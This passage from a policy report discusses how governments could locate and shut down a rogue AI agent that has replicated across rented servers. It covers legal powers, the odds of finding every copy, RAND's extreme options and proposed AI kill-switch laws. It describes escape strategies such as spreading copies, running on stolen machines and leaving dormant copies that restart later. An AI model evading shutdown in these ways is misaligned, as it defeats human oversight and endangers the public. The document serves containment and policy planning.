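If a host refuses to act, police with a warrant can seize a server used in a crime. A government or a private victim can also ask a court for an injunction, as prosecutors did against botnets whose operators they could not name. A US federal judge can grant a temporary order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days. In every case the applicant has to show a legal wrong, such as hacking or fraud. In the EU, a host that knows about illegal activity on its servers can lose its protection from liability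 unless it acts quickly, which gives it a reason to cooperate before anyone goes to court.

The American rule on emergency requests covers only the voluntary disclosure of records and does not require a host to shut anything down. A president has wider powers over communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but no president has tested them on a cloud data centre. A large American host would probably comply with an urgent FBI request anyway, because its contract with the customer already allows it to.

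The host can cut off the machine's network connection and save its disk and memory for investigators. Deleting the machine would be a mistake, because it may hold passwords, payment keys and the addresses of the agent's copies. Disconnecting it also does less harm than deleting it if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, or if the account belongs to a bystander whose server the agent has broken into.

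None of these powers reaches a server in a country that will not help. Governments can still sanction the host or press its upstream provider to disconnect it, and companies elsewhere can cut off the agent's access to its model or freeze its money. A government could also attack the server itself, as the US military's Cyber Command did when it disrupted the Trickbot botnet in 2020, though the botnet's operators soon recovered. Such an attack may also anger the country hosting the server and destroy evidence that investigators need.

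### Why finding most of the copies is not enough

If an agent has 20 copies on different servers, and investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each one, they will find 18 on average. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To have a 90% chance of finding every copy, they would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

Stopping all the copies is harder than finding them, because some hosts will refuse to switch them off or will respond too late. If investigators have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 copies, and hosts switch off 95% of those found, each copy has an 85.5% chance of being stopped (0.9 × 0.95). The chance of stopping all 20 is then only about 4%. If two copies survived and the number doubled every week, it would return to 20 in a little over three weeks.

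Links between copies improve the odds of finding them all. If the copies shared a wallet or contacted the same server, finding one might lead to the others. If finding any one copy always revealed the rest, investigators would fail only if they missed all 20, so they would almost certainly find every copy. A second search would help even without such links. If it found each missed copy with probability 0.9, the chance of finding all 20 would rise to about 82%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, since the copies that escaped the first search are likely to be the best hidden.

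The surviving copies may not achieve much, however. Each has to pay for its rented server, and few agents seem able to cover their costs. A copy with $3,000 in its wallet, renting a single AI chip for $1,800 a month, would last about seven weeks. Investigators who had already frozen the agent's money or cut off its income might only have to wait until the copies could no longer pay for their servers.

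Computing power is another constraint. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, points out that a rogue AI might have to gather it from scattered devices, while its opponents could use whole data centres. A surviving copy may also do nothing more if it has finished its task or lost contact with the copies that assigned its work.

This reply is strong for an agent that pays rent and was never trying to survive, but weaker for one that runs on stolen computers, as the PlugX worm did for years after its controllers had gone. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies that restart once the authorities relax their measures. A dormant copy needs almost no money or computing power, so a month without activity would not prove that the agent was gone.

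### RAND's assessment of the extreme options

If investigators cannot find every copy, a government might consider measures that work without locating them. Vermeer, who also co-wrote the report on the RAND exercise, examines three such measures that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considers them only for an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government, and he finds serious problems with each.

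The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

Even then, many of the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding can cut the pulse's strength by a factor of ten, and data centres may be as well shielded. The pulse would be more likely to damage the electricity grid, which people would need at least as much as the AI would. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

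The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names:** The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. Nine are based in the United States, which makes this option more practical. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use IP addresses without any lookup.
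- **Cables and exchanges:** Governments could disconnect the places where networks meet. Shutting the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important undersea cables would disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but would not remove it from any machine. It would also disrupt banks, public safety and much else, and people would have to organise the clean-up without internet access.

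The third option is to send other software after the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they remain speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to succeed that its makers could lose control of it too.

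Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries. This conclusion does not apply to an agent on a handful of known servers. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says that more targeted responses would probably be better than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse when authorities can identify the targets. Better tracing would therefore reduce the need for extreme measures.

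### Plans for an AI emergency

Gruetzemacher's framework matches the response to the severity of the incident. The mildest class covers measures that affect at most one data centre, such as isolating a system. The next allows governments to close groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most severe allows them to shut down power and other critical infrastructure. An agent on a few rented servers would normally call for the mildest class. In every class, containing the AI is only the first step, because the danger returns if authorities lift their measures before removing it.

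The framework leaves detection and verification out of scope. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when both are poor, but his most severe measures require "extremely high-confidence verification", which he admits may be hard to get quickly. The framework also recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate escalation for hostile AIs, but doesn't explain how to tell the two apart during an incident. RAND's participants wanted to make a similar distinction and didn't know how.

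RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) identified another gap, the lack of clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 that would set some. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI company to slow or shut down a model. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the department could act after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

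Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. This broad definition would probably cover OpenAI's July incident, in which nobody died. By contrast, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) uses "catastrophe" only for events on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

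A bipartisan bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, so one earning $500 million a year from the model could lose that revenue in 25 days. That should persuade a company to cut off customers who use the model through its own service. But a developer can't switch off an open-weight model running on a server someone else has rented, so the government would still have to find the machine and approach its host.

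The bill had not become law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took their seats. The government has also acted without it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in June by imposing export controls. The export controls worked on a known company with a strong interest in obeying the law.

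A British proposal would come closer to reaching the rented server. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed regulations that would let a minister, in an emergency, order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it uses or deploys. In the House of Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government had not endorsed Sobel's amendment when A-Team Insight covered it. An AI application may keep running elsewhere after one data centre closes, according to the article. Closing a data centre would also cut off its other customers, so an order against a single system would usually be better if the host could identify the right machine.

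British preparations otherwise seem to be at an early stage. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament how it coordinates its preparations for a loss of control over AI. In a reply on 5 March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously and pointed to research by the AI Security Institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

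China acted earlier. The Strategist reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and that national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. A national plan can specify in advance which agency takes charge, but a Chinese agency would still need foreign help to stop copies of an agent on servers abroad.

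The United States has no equivalent. The Future Society's *AI security policy* says that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system becomes dangerously capable. Incident reports might help investigators identify an agent that has escaped from a company, if the company has noticed. They would be less useful when the operator is hiding or no longer exists, because nobody would file one.
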